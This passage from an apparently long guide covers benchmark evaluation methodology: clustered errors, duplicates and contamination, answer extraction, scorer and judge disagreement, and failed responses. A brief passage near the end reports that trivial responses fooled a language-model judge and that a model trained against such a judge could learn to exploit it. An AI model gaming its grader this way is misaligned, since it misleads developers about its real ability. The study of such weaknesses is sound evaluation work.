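| Unique, wrong | 280 | −0.69 | 133.3 |
| Repeated, right | 90 | 0.93 | 77.8 |
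| Repeated, wrong | 10 | −2.07 | 42.8 |

The last column adds up to about 294.4. The square root of that sum, divided by 1,000, is 0.0172, so the clustered standard error is 1.72 points, compared with 1.46 points if the rows are treated as independent. Using 625 as the sample size in the ordinary formula gives 1.85 points. That is too high here because it assumes that scores are unrelated to group size, but this model gets most of the repeated items right.

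Clustering corrects the margin of error but leaves the score at 69.0%. Deleting the extra copies gives almost the same standard error, 1.70 points, but lowers the score to 63.75%. Clustering therefore doesn't correct the score when accidental copies give some questions too much weight.

The correction can be large on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. For MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 and the ordinary one 0.86. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives a rough effective sample size of 1,000 for DROP and 700 for MGSM. The MGSM translations add information beyond the 250 original problems, but far less than 2,500 unrelated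 problems would. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering changed the standard error by only 10%.

### When to delete and when to cluster

Related questions are worth keeping if each tests something the others don't. Deleting nine of every ten MGSM items would defeat the purpose of a multilingual test, and several questions about one passage can test different skills. Deliberate paraphrases also belong in clusters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording a question can change a model's performance in either direction. An evaluator who deletes the paraphrases can't measure that inconsistency.

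When rows differ only in spacing or option order, it is usually better to keep one and delete the rest. The extra copies may provide a little information about the model's consistency, but running every item several times measures this better. If the copies have conflicting reference answers, someone has to find out which is right before keeping either.

When clusters differ greatly in size, the evaluator can also average the scores within each cluster, then average across clusters. In the worked example, this gives 63.75% without deleting anything. On a reading test, it gives every passage equal weight, which is sensible if the passages are meant to represent the texts that users will bring. Instead of using the formula for the standard error, the evaluator can resample whole clusters at random many times and measure how much the score varies. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*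 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with images that each come with several captions and human ratings.

### The audit of TMMLU+

TMMLU+ is a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese, drawn largely from the same Taiwanese exams as OpenTWBench. In an audit of TMMLU+ reported in October 2026, Huang and colleagues found 821 duplicate groups covering 1,720 of its 23,072 rows. Keeping one copy from each group would remove 899 rows, or 3.9%. Even if a model that scored 70% had answered all 899 correctly, removing them would lower its score by only about 1.2 points. Repeats are much more common in the exam papers themselves. When Huang and colleagues built their own benchmark, they merged 265,736 of the 629,343 extracted questions (42%) as reprints.

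Duplicates also make it easy to check the reference answers, since both copies should have the same one. Huang and colleagues first compared the answer letters and found 322 apparent conflicts. But the options are often in a different order in each copy, so the right answer can be A in one and C in the other. When they compared the answer texts, only one real conflict remained, a chemistry question with the answer 5 in one copy and 7 in the other. This is good evidence that the answer key is accurate, although the check covers only repeated questions and cannot detect an error that both copies share.

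The more serious problem is overlap between splits, the parts into which benchmark makers divide their data. The test split is for scoring, and the others are for training, tuning or providing worked examples in the prompt. In TMMLU+, 136 of the 20,160 test items also appear in another split, including 22 in the training split. An evaluator who draws worked examples from these splits may show the model a test question along with its answer. The 136 items are 0.7% of the test split, so they can't raise an overall score by more than 0.7 points. But only models that trained on the other splits or saw examples from them can benefit.

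### Clean subsets

Developers can deal with overlap before or after training. Before training, they can remove training documents that match a benchmark, which leaves the benchmark complete. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, searched for shared sequences of eight tokens and removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. After training, developers can instead drop the test items found in the training data and report a score on the rest, known as the clean subset.

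The clean subset depends on the training data, so it differs from model to model. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large text collections for benchmark questions. It found none of AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, in two older collections, but 10% of it in a web crawl from January 2025. A model trained on the crawl would have a smaller clean subset of AIME 2024 than a model trained on either older collection.

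Scoring each model only on items absent from its own training data can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models each get 70% of 1,000 items right, with 90% on 200 easy, widely quoted items and 65% on the other 800. Neither has memorised anything, but the 200 easy items appear in the first model's training data, while none of the items appear in the second's. Removing the overlapping items lowers the first model's score to 65% and leaves the second's at 70%. The first model's developer might also wrongly conclude that memorisation had added 5 points to the original score.

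*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) compares the clean score with scores after removing the same number of items at random, and concludes that overlap had no major effect on its models. This test accounts for sampling noise but not for difficulty. In the example above, removing the 200 easy items would lower the score far more than removing 200 items at random, even though the model had memorised nothing.

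It is fairer to remove the same items for every model. In *FlexiSLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers spoken questions aloud. Its training data contained 36% of the questions in SD-QA, 20% of those in Llama Questions, and no more than 1.5% of those in any of the other six test sets. When they removed the exact matches for all models and recomputed the scores, overall scores fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and none of the 12 model configurations changed rank.

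The stable ranking hides part of the effect. The six FlexiSLM configurations lost 1.3 to 1.9 points, while the six other models lost 0.4 to 1.1. One FlexiSLM configuration's lead over Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from 1.0 point to 0.2. The difference is clearer on SD-QA:

| Model | SD-QA before | SD-QA after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiSLM (best configuration) | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62 | 56 | −6 |
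| Fun-Audio-Chat | 54 | 49 | −5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52 | 49 | −3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 47 | 44 | −3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 37 | 35 | −2 |

All the models did worse on the remaining questions, which suggests that the removed ones were easier. Many of the removed questions were simple factual ones, such as what language Chechens speak. FlexiSLM's score fell by about 6 points more than the average of the others, so it probably also benefited from having been trained on the questions. The order did change on this test set, where a FlexiSLM configuration designed to use less computation went from one point ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni to four points behind. Li and colleagues removed only the questions found in FlexiSLM's training data, so any overlap with the other models' data remains in the comparison.

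A stricter rule drops an item if any of the compared models may have memorised it. According to *swe bench*, a set of third-party notes, Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based auditor estimated how likely each model was to have memorised its solution to a SWE-bench problem, and Anthropic removed the flagged problems from every model's score. Every model is then scored on the same items, but adding another model to the comparison can remove more items and change the other models' scores.

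The amount of overlap also depends on what the evaluator counts. Zhang and colleagues audited collections of human ratings for image captions, which developers use to train and test programs that score captions. One training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in another collection's test set but only 32% of its image-caption pairs, because the overlapping pairs had more ratings each. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the programs without the duplicates to measure the effect. One program had benefited from the duplicates only on the duplicated ratings, and the benefit grew with further training. Another had benefited by less than one point.

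Retraining a large language model to measure overlap is usually too expensive, so *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares results on each question's original wording with results on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a better result on the original suggests that the model memorised the published question. But *Same Question, Different Answers* found that rewording can change results without any memorisation, so a gap on a few questions is weak evidence. A consistent gap that only one model shows is stronger evidence.

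### Semantic duplicates that survive filtering

Most filters for training data look for shared text, so they miss paraphrases and translations. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this limitation in its own filtering. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched far larger ones after training on rephrased or translated test items.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test problems. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They then applied published filters, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, to the confirmed duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates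 and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

These figures use a broad definition of a duplicate. A training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the example poses a more general task. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such functions. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore better evidence that its tasks are ordinary than that its questions leaked. This doesn't affect the finding that text filters miss nearly all such matches.

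Duplicates in the training data can also raise scores on test items that have no duplicates there. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so dropping every item with a duplicate would have left the inflated score almost unchanged. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items made little difference, so familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the gain.

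The effect was smaller when they added duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about four per test item in every 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unmatched half than the same models trained without duplicates. This estimate is less certain because the rate comes from MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common, and the training data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on semantic duplicates barely helped and in one case lowered accuracy.

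*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) found no consistent difference between models trained with and without a text filter. Either the overlap was too small to matter, or the filter left most of the harmful material in place. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. If a model improves only on the main benchmark, its gain may be specific to that benchmark, even if a text search finds no overlap.

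## Reading the answer out of the response

The scorer has to mark each response right or wrong, which is easy when a model returns only the letter B. It is harder when the response contains pages of reasoning, revises its answer along the way and ends with a formula that looks different from the reference answer. Models also write their answers in different ways, so a scorer that suits one model may give a lower score to another that answers just as many questions correctly.

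### The four steps

A full scorer can fail at any of four steps: removing the model's reasoning, finding the final answer in what remains, normalising it (rewriting it in a standard form) and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference.

Reasoning models usually put markers around their preliminary reasoning so that a program can cut it out. If the reasoning stays in, an extraction rule can take a tentative answer instead of the final one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models, gives an example from Qwen3-32B. A rule that looks for phrases such as "X is the answer" took a tentative answer from the middle of the reasoning. It missed the final answer because the model had added mathematical formatting and written out the option's text instead of its letter. Cutting out the reasoning is difficult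 when the model never finishes it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 2.8% to 6.8% of responses had no end marker, depending on the model. A rule that takes the last capital letter standing alone still found a letter in nearly all of Qwen3-8B's unfinished responses, and 42.1% of them counted as right.

The next step is to locate the answer. One task in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues requires a CVSS vector, a coded description of how severe a software vulnerability is. The prompt tells the model to put the vector on the last line, but the benchmark's code takes the last vector anywhere in the response. These two rules disagree on 30.4% of the responses where at least one of them finds a vector. They never disagree for GPT-5.4, but they disagree on 96.5% of Primus-Merged's responses. In one example, Primus-Merged gives the correct vector and then continues with unrelated text,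 so the vector is not on the last line. Searching the whole response can also give credit too easily. On a related task, Llama-3.3 named the right category of weakness early, then switched between several others without settling on one. A search for the reference answer anywhere in the text would have marked this response as right.

Normalising converts different ways of writing the same answer into one form. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, gives the example of "19,000 crore" and "nineteen thousand crore" (a crore is ten million). In mathematics, the scorer often has to parse the answer into a form that an algebra program can handle. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists failures of the company's previous scorer, which read the equation 2x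 + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0.

Even a correctly parsed answer can fail the equivalence test. The same scorer treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. The opposite mistake is to accept every expression algebraically equal to the reference. If a problem asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, a response that repeats that expression is equal to the reference answer (x − 1)² but doesn't solve the problem.

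### Option probabilities and the MMLU dispute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can therefore compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the most probable letter as the model's answer, without reading a response.

In 2023 a dispute broke out over how to read models' answers to the exam benchmark MMLU. Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower scores than Meta's own paper had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to three implementations of MMLU. The original code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a Stanford evaluation library, takes the most probable token from the model's whole vocabulary, so the model gets no credit if some other word is more probable than the correct letter. EleutherAI's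 library, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including the text of each option.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B was 7.8 points ahead of Falcon-40B under the original code and 3.9 points behind it under EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's method raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score from roughly the level of guessing to 33.3%, so it didn't lower every model's score. The prompts also differed slightly, so the way of reading the answer may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI later changed its library's method to match the original.

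Option probabilities can also rank models differently from written answers. On RedSage-Bench, the 30,000-question cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Gemma-4 therefore led Qwen3.6 by 27 points on the first measure and trailed it by 40 on the second.

The method has become less useful as models have changed, because it records what a model would answer immediately and can't measure one that reasons first. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities, so Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had models write out a letter instead.

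### Pattern matching

To read written answers, evaluators commonly use search patterns called regular expressions. Small differences between patterns can matter enormously. The code for RedSage-Bench computes three scores from the same responses without saying which is official. Exact match requires the response to consist of the right letter and nothing else. Prefix match requires the response to begin with it. The third score uses a regular expression to search for the letter. Berriche and colleagues report all three:

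| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Primus-Merged often gives the right letter first and then continues in prose, so it scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Foundation-Sec leads it by 78.8 points under exact match but trails it by 0.9 points under prefix match. Prefix match is also unsafe as a default, because it can read a response that starts "A common mistake is" as the answer A.

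Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the problem across 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. They separated the difference between each model's two scores into the part from responses where the pattern found no answer and the part from answers that the scorer compared wrongly with the reference.

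| Model and type of task | Change in score (points) | No answer found | Wrong comparison | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |

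A natural check on an extractor is to count the responses from which it extracts nothing. This would have revealed the problem with Llama-3 70B but almost none of Qwen-3 32B's loss, because the pattern nearly always found something in that model's responses. Gemma-3 27B lost more points than Qwen-3 32B but hardly moved in the ranking, because other models also lost many points on those tasks.

### How closely the methods agree with people

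Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, checked several methods against human readers. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, with four kinds of prompt. Four annotators read a sample of 1,000 cases and recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers.

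| Method | Free response | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | Not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with one another | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the response format is fixed, the regular expressions are almost as good as the trained extractor. All the automatic methods do worse when the model writes freely, but the annotators' agreement falls much less, so much of the disagreement comes from the extractors rather than from responses that nobody could interpret.

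Requiring a fixed format makes answers easier to extract, but it can lower performance. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 points lower with the fixed format than with free responses, as measured by xFinder. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the drop may be smaller for current models that finish reasoning before they start the formatted answer.

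### Symbolic algebra and the 2025 rescoring

Mathematical answers don't come from a short list of options, so a scorer has to recognise equal expressions. Math-Verify, an open-source scorer from Hugging Face, combines flexible extraction with SymPy, a computer algebra library. In February 2025 Hugging Face used it to re-evaluate all 3,751 models submitted to its leaderboard on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems.

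The average model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. But scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, and scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The old scorer looked for a set closing sentence beginning "Final answer is", while DeepSeek models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around them. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially. On the overall leaderboard, which includes other benchmarks, the top four stayed in place, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

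The old scorer already used SymPy, so symbolic algebra alone can't explain the improvement. Math-Verify changed extraction, parsing and comparison together, and Hugging Face did not report how much each contributed.

### Three scores for the same Qwen3-8B responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, comes closer to separating the causes. It takes eight responses from Qwen3-8B to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scores all 4,000 in three ways. The prompt asks for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 was trained to put final answers in a box, and it often does that and leaves out the requested line.

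Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters, tidies up the notation and checks whether the result is the same string as the reference. Scorer B does the same but looks for a boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line. Scorer C is Math-Verify with its default settings.

| Model and benchmark | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
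| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the first gain of 59.60 points comes entirely from extraction, because scorers A and B differ only in where they look for the answer. The post attributes the second gain, 18.20 points, to symbolic equivalence. Scorer C treats 2√2 as equal to √8 and 0.5 as equal to 1/2, while B compares strings and marks both pairs as different.

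This second attribution is less certain because Math-Verify also locates answers in its own way, but the AIME results support it. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a correct answer is rarely written in a different but equal form. If C's advantage came mostly from better extraction, it should also be large on AIME, but it is only 2.5 to 3.3 points there. Some of the 18.20 points may still come from wrong answers marked correct. One of the post's examples of a recovered answer is x² − 2x + 1, where the reference is (x − 1)². The recovered answer would be wrong if the problem asked for factors.

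The choice of scorer also reverses the order of the two models on MATH-500. Qwen3-14B is 16.5 points ahead under A, but Qwen3-8B is 6.4 points ahead under B and 1.8 ahead under C.

### When training changes the format

The post came out of work on CRISP, a method that trains a model to reason more briefly. CRISP cut the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. It also led the model to use less mathematical formatting in its answers and to write the "Answer:" line more often.

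| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| After training | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Change (points) | +66.42 | +7.55 | −3.35 |

A developer who used only scorer A could report that shorter reasoning had more than quadrupled the model's accuracy. Under scorer C, the same training slightly lowered accuracy. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* recommends applying one scorer to both versions of a model. This is necessary but not enough, because every column in the table follows that advice, and whether the training appears to help still depends on the scorer.

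Even the small loss under C is mostly a scoring error. With its default settings, Math-Verify can miss an answer on a plain "Answer:" line if the answer is a word, a letter or an expression without the usual mathematical markup. A second search for such answers recovered correct answers from 129 of the trained model's 4,000 responses, which adds 3.2 points to its score. The search added at most 0.73 points to the score before training, so the loss shrinks to less than one point. For Qwen3-14B, the second search changes a loss of 3.5 points under scorer C to a gain of at least 1.2.

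### Language models as extractors and judges

A language model can extract an answer and compare it with the reference in one step. It can handle phrasing that fixed patterns miss, but it may also answer the question itself instead of extracting the other model's answer. Molfese and colleagues tested this by giving xFinder responses that didn't choose an option. With one prompt on MMLU-Redux, the larger version of xFinder returned an option anyway 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were correct, compared with about 25% expected from guessing among four options. The tested model could therefore get credit for the extractor's knowledge.

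xFinder also rarely notices contradictions. In one response, the reasoning concludes that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but the last line chooses Africa. Molfese and colleagues' annotators had instructions to mark such responses as having no valid answer. On 1,000 deliberately contradictory responses, the larger xFinder did so only 1.9% of the time.

Judging equivalence can be harder still, especially in advanced mathematics. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and released the result as Omni-MATH-2. They scored five models on 4,181 of its problems with two judges: Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's creators trained for the task, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI.

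| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% |

Kimi K2 Thinking ranks first when Omni-Judge grades the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks first when GPT-5 mini does. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. They excluded cases with faulty problems or reference answers, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Most of its errors were failures to recognise equivalent answers. In one case, it treated (3 + √93)/6 and 1/2 + √93/6 as different numbers.

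GPT-5's two scores differ by only about one point, or about 44 of the 4,181 problems, even though the scorers disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out. Similar average scores are therefore poor evidence that two scorers agree.

The review provides convincing evidence about Omni-Judge but weaker evidence about the new ranking. The mathematicians sampled only the judges' disagreements about GPT-5's answers, although Gemini 3 Pro's score changed the most. They also didn't review answers on which the judges agreed, and both judges could be wrong about those.

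Judges are more dependable on easier material. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge in their common harness and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade nearly all of the other models' responses. Their verdicts matched 99.6% of the time. Human annotators found that GPT-5.4 had graded 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases correctly. But about 85% of what it graded was multiple-choice questions, so these figures don't show that it could grade olympiad mathematics equally well.

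### How scoring errors affect the gap between models

A scorer can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. If p is a model's true accuracy, β the share of its right answers that the scorer rejects and α the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts, the measured accuracy is

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

If α and β are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. As long as α and β sum to less than 1, the better model still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of scorers that developers use in training, cites a language-model judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. With these rates as α and β, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 10.

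The ranking of models can change when the scorer's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 2% of one model's right answers and 20% of the other's, the models score 78.4% and 64%.

Strict scorers are prone to rejecting right answers written in unusual forms. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) checks answers with a strict chain of parsing and symbolic algebra. In an audit of 400 responses, the chain accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected right ones because of their form. These errors affected about 8.7% of the responses it graded, compared with 0.7% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers. A model that often writes answers in unusual forms would lose more points than one that doesn't.

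With a lenient judge, the risk is instead that a model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase fooled one judge, Llama-3-70B, 80.6% of the time on average. The risk is greater if a developer trains a model against the same kind of judge that later scores it.

### Cleaning rules written for particular models

When evaluators notice that a scorer is misreading a model's answers, they often add a rule to fix it. The rule may be correct and still favour that model, as can happen when evaluators repair only the tests that one model failed. Suppose models F and G each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the extractor misses 100 of each model's correct answers. F puts those answers in boxes, while G writes out the option's text. Both score 70%. The evaluator inspects only F's failures and adds a fallback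 for boxed answers. This recovers all 100 answers for F and 10 for G, so F now scores 80% and G 71%, even though every newly credited answer is correct and the same code applies to both models.

This can easily happen when developers compare their own model with others, because they have more reason to look closely at its failures. The second search in the CRISP comparison was also written after a study of the trained model's responses, and it helped that model several times more than the original model. But the original model had few answers left to recover, so the correction made the comparison more accurate.

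Evaluators can also give one model special treatment in the prompt. When Mai and Liang ran MMLU on 25 models, Claude 3 replied in complete sentences instead of single letters. They added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for Claude 3 alone, and disclosed this. That is a reasonable way to measure Claude's knowledge, but giving every model the same instruction would have made the comparison better, since it would also have helped any other model with a milder form of the problem.

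The case for model-specific rules is that no common rule is neutral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% under a loose extraction rule, while R1-Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from DeepSeek, scored 85.1%. With a prompt and rule based on Qwen's recommendations, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% and R1-Qwen3-8B scored 85.8%. Using either method for both models favours one of them.

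Jo and colleagues instead show the model its own response, followed by "Answer:", and have it state its answer again. On MMLU, this raised each model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over whichever of the five rules had scored that model highest. The method removes much of the need for custom patterns, but it gives the model another chance to answer. A model that ran out of space while reasoning can get credit for a question it never finished, so the evaluator should report those cases separately.

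### Whether following the format is part of the ability

Some evaluators would argue against correcting any of these models' scores. The prompt gave every model the same format instruction, and some models did not follow it. In many applications another program reads the model's output, and that program can't use a correct answer in the wrong place. Strict scoring also discourages hedging, because a model can't get credit by listing several answers that happen to include the right one.

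The opposing argument is that a mathematics score should measure mathematics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. None of the eight benchmarks in Berriche and colleagues' audit is designed to measure format-following. The required format is also often arbitrary. A model that boxes its answers fails scorer A but would pass a scorer that requires boxes, even though its general ability to follow instructions is the same.

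The second argument is stronger for benchmarks meant to measure knowledge or reasoning. A reader who sees 18.55% on MATH-500 will wrongly conclude that the model is bad at mathematics. But the first argument is correct that a model should have to commit to one answer. An evaluator can reasonably mark a response wrong for giving two incompatible answers, but not for putting the answer in a box. Where format matters to users, the evaluator can separately report the share of responses that followed the instructions. For Qwen3-8B, users would learn much more from a high mathematics score and a low format score than from 18.55% alone.

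### What a fair rule requires

The evaluator should settle on the extraction rule before seeing the compared models' scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding fallbacks until the ranking looks right. Jo and colleagues cite the fact that larger Qwen3 models outscored smaller ones as support for their method, but this is weak evidence, since a scorer biased towards larger models would produce the same order.

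Specifying the rule requires giving the code, its version and its settings, because a library's name is not specific enough. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, two commands that print the same fraction at different sizes, but *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* says that Math-Verify handles such differences. Different versions or settings could explain the conflict.

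The same rule, including any fallbacks, should then apply to every model. If the evaluator later finds a fault in the rule, they should check every model's stored responses for similar extraction faults, correct the rule, and rescore all the responses.

Finally, someone has to check a sample of responses from each model by hand. A pooled sample can hide a problem that affects only one model, as in the CVSS example with GPT-5.4 and Primus-Merged. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, compares a human annotator's marks with the results of pattern matching and of a language-model judge. The annotator marked 100 responses from each of three models on each of four benchmarks, 1,200 in total.

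A sample of 100 is enough to catch the large failures in this section but not small ones. If a check of n responses finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, the approximate 95% upper limit. A sample of 100 with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, which could decide a close comparison. It also helps to sample responses marked right and wrong separately. If a model scores 90%, a random sample of 100 contains only about 10 responses marked wrong, and the checker can find right answers that the scorer rejected only among those 10.

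## Missing, refused and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no answer to extract. The model may refuse the question, the hosting company may return an error, or a limit set by the evaluator may end the response too early. The evaluator then has to decide whether to try again, count the item as wrong or report it separately. A deliberate "I don't know" is different because the response is complete and readable.

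### What causes an unusable response

The right treatment depends mostly on whether the model, the service that hosts it or the evaluator caused the failure.

| Failure | Usual cause | Treatment when the aim is to measure the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | Model | Count as wrong and report the refusal rate |
| Block by a provider's safety filter | Service | Report apart, or count as wrong when comparing products |
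| Empty output | Any of the three | Check the logs before deciding |
| Response runs out of tokens | Evaluator or service if the limit is too low, model if it loops | Raise the limit and rerun, then count the rest as wrong |
| Format the extractor cannot read | Evaluator, sometimes the model | Correct the extractor and re-score |
| Rate limit or server error | Service | Retry |
| Timeout | Service or evaluator | Retry with more time |
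| Invalid request | Evaluator | Correct the request and rerun |
| Failure of the judge | Evaluator | Grade the stored response again |

Hosting companies cause many of these failures. In Epoch AI's comparison of hosts on GPQA-Diamond, rate-limit errors were especially common for GLM-4.6 when requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many hosts. Some responses timed out after 10 minutes, and a few models occasionally repeated the same text until they ran out of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI dropped the hosts that allow fewer.

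Hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The newest model in a comparison may therefore have the most unusable responses for reasons unrelated to its ability. Some host faults do not produce unusable responses, so counting those responses would miss the fault. For example, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels of the setting.

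Retrying is harmless when the failure has nothing to do with the response, as with a rate limit, but it changes the measurement when the model caused the failure. Suppose a model gets stuck in a loop on half of its attempts at a question and otherwise answers correctly. Its chance of a right answer is 50% with one attempt and about 94% with up to three retries. A model that finishes with a wrong answer is not retried.

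Retrying also does nothing for an invalid request. GPT-5.4's SecEval requests would have failed every time until the evaluator raised the five-token limit.

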